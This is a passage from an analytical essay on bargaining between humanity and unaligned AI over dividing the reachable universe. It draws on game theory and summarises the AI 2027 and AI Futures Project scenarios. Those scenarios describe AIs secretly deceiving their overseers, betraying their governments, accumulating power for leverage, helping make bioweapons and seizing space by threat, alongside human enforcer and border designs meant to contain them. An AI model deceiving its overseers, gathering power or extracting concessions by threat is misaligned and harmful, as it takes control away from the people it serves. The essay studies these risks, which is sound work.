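Different growth rates could also undo a division that looked safe. Suppose people hold 90% of the industry in space and the AI holds 10%, but people's industry doubles every 15 months while the AI's doubles every 12. The AI would catch up in about 16 years. If the agreement gave each side galaxies in proportion to its industry at departure, people's share would by then have fallen from 90% to 50%.

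Fixing the shares in advance would remove that incentive to grow, but an AI that became strong enough could still ignore the agreement. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how fast AIs improve. He points out that this would be hard to negotiate, because any deal that lets an AI improve itself a little also lets it become a little more powerful.

A patient AI should find such a limit easy to accept because it loses so little by waiting. The same reasoning appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in April 2025, in which one AI accepts a few years' delay in settling space because hurrying might give people a chance to stop it.

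The two sides could also shorten the dangerous period by sending their fleets soon after agreeing, since later growth at home wouldn't help either side catch the fastest probes. But a hurried launch would leave less time to check where the other side's probes were going and what they would do on arrival.

### How two scenarios handle the bargain

Both endings of *AI 2027* include a deal between rival AIs. These stories about what might happen are not evidence of how real AIs would bargain, but they show in some detail what such a deal might need.

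In the ending where the United States slows down, an American AI called Safer-4 serves the people in charge of it, while its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, secretly doesn't. DeepCent-2 offers to betray China. Safer-4 gets most of space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 hardly cares about the Earth, so it will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few more percent of space.

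In the other ending, both AIs are unaligned. Instead of dividing space, they design a common successor that pursues the goals of both. The successor kills almost everyone in 2030. The deal prevents a war between the AIs, but it does nothing for people because neither AI represents them.

The AIs in both endings distrust each other, so they jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace themselves. In the slowdown ending, its overriding goal is to enforce their treaty, and it runs on new chips that can't run anything else. Both sides replace their old chips gradually. If one side broke the deal after replacing 30% of its chips, it would have to fight the new AI running on those chips as well as its rival. Once both sides had replaced most of their chips, the new AI would search for hidden data centres on both sides.

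This depends on someone knowing how to give a superintelligent AI a chosen goal and confirm that the AI has that goal. If people could already do that reliably, they would have much less reason to worry about unaligned AIs. The method could still help with an unaligned AI that already existed, but people would have to rely on their own AIs to check the design.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a similar bargain on worse terms for people. Two unaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, have spread through several countries' armed forces and helped terrorists make biological weapons. Although they put their chance of taking over at only 10%, together they get 75% of space, and an aligned AI called Elara-3 keeps 25% for the United States and its allies.

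In Fearon's model, people with a 90% chance of winning would settle for 25% only if a war would destroy at least 72% of everything. AI Futures Project explains the result by saying that Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths in a war and, like the people it represents, would rather take a smaller share than risk losing everything. The unaligned AIs have less to lose, so they are more willing to gamble, which gives them an advantage in the negotiation.

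The period before the enforcer is ready is the hardest part. The unaligned AIs remain ready to attack throughout it, and making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. Until better checks are available, governments shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They also have to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total and watch for new biological weapons.

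AI Futures Project thinks the deal could just as plausibly collapse into a world war, and says it chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work through. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped choose the scenario's events, found them a little too fast and optimistic, although he said similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises. He also thought the United States might have refused to negotiate and won everything.

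### Keeping a border for millions of years

Neither scenario covers in much detail what happens once the probes are far from home. The size of the offer needed depends heavily on how reliable the AI thinks people are. An AI that has a 60% chance of winning and faces a threat with a kd of 0.5 must expect at least 30% of space in peace to accept a deal. If it thinks people are 90% likely to keep their word, an offer of about 33% is enough. If it thinks they are only 50% likely to keep it, they have to offer 60%.

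Nobody could police the reachable universe from Earth. If an AI's probe landed in a galaxy assigned to humans 100 million light years away, the news would take 100 million years to reach Earth, and a response would take at least as long again. The two sides would therefore have to inspect each other's probes before launch or put a jointly built enforcer on every probe. These enforcers would be similar to the guard AIs that Forethought proposed for colonies, with the same risk that some would fail.

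A good border would be easy to recognise and hard to cross by accident. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that countries often limit wars at conspicuous lines, such as shorelines, because each side expects the other to notice them too. The gaps between groups of galaxies could be borders of this kind. A border through the middle of a galaxy would be much worse, since it would keep the two sides close enough to attack each other.

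People could give an AI a tenth of the reachable universe by assigning it every galaxy within about 37 degrees of one direction in the sky. Each side could then tell from a probe's heading whether it was leaving for the right region. A probe could still turn later, or stop at a star and build other probes that went elsewhere, so each side would need to inspect the probes as well as watch the launches.

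If defenders have a strong advantage, the agreement will need little enforcement once both sides have settled their galaxies. The danger is greatest while the galaxies are still empty, so people would need to send their own probes early enough to occupy what the agreement gave them.

A border might also help limit a war that the agreement failed to prevent. Goldstein gives an example in which two sides get 0.4 each if both hold back and 0.1 each if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

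Goldstein worries that people and AIs would lack the similarities that make such restraint possible. People have cities and civilians to protect, but AIs may have nothing equivalent, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of computers that people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. If people and AIs had both settled galaxies, they could match those more easily, although the AIs would still have no equivalent of the Earth.

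The parties might change, and descendants who no longer shared their founders' goals might not honour the agreement. On the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040*, another scenario, one commenter said they would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same beliefs for more than a couple of thousand years. Another asked what would stop the settlers from using AIs to keep their beliefs fixed. Keeping everyone's goals fixed would make a border more secure but prevent people from learning that they had been wrong.

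An enforcer strong enough to prevent this could also be dangerous. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, but warns that trying to impose them could produce a totalitarian or stagnant society. An enforcer that only protected a border would be less worrying than one that controlled what happened on each side of it.

### Giving space away for good

A promise of space could also encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 builds up its power partly to get better terms. If people offer more to an AI that can do more harm, other AIs have a reason to become more dangerous before they negotiate. People could reduce this incentive by setting an offer early and refusing to raise it, but they might not be able to keep to that if the alternative were war.

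Goldstein also favors more ordinary ways of making peace valuable. He suggests giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would lose profitable trade if they fought. He would also let them take part in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight one another. Trade might help while people still had something an AI wanted, but an AI that could build everything for itself would have little reason to protect that trade.

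A treaty that divides space with an AI also raises the question of who has the right to give space away. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to the scenario's ending, in which today's differences in wealth become permanent property rights over space and some people buy up others' galaxies. The objection is about divisions among people, but it applies at least as strongly to a treaty with an AI, because the treaty would bind everyone born afterwards to a bargain that a few governments had made under threat.

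People could try to keep their options open by granting the AI its share for only a limited time. An AI that wanted lasting resources would value a temporary share much less than a permanent one. If it expected to hold a tenth of space for a billion years and then lose most of that share, it would have good reason to fight for the rest of space while it still could.
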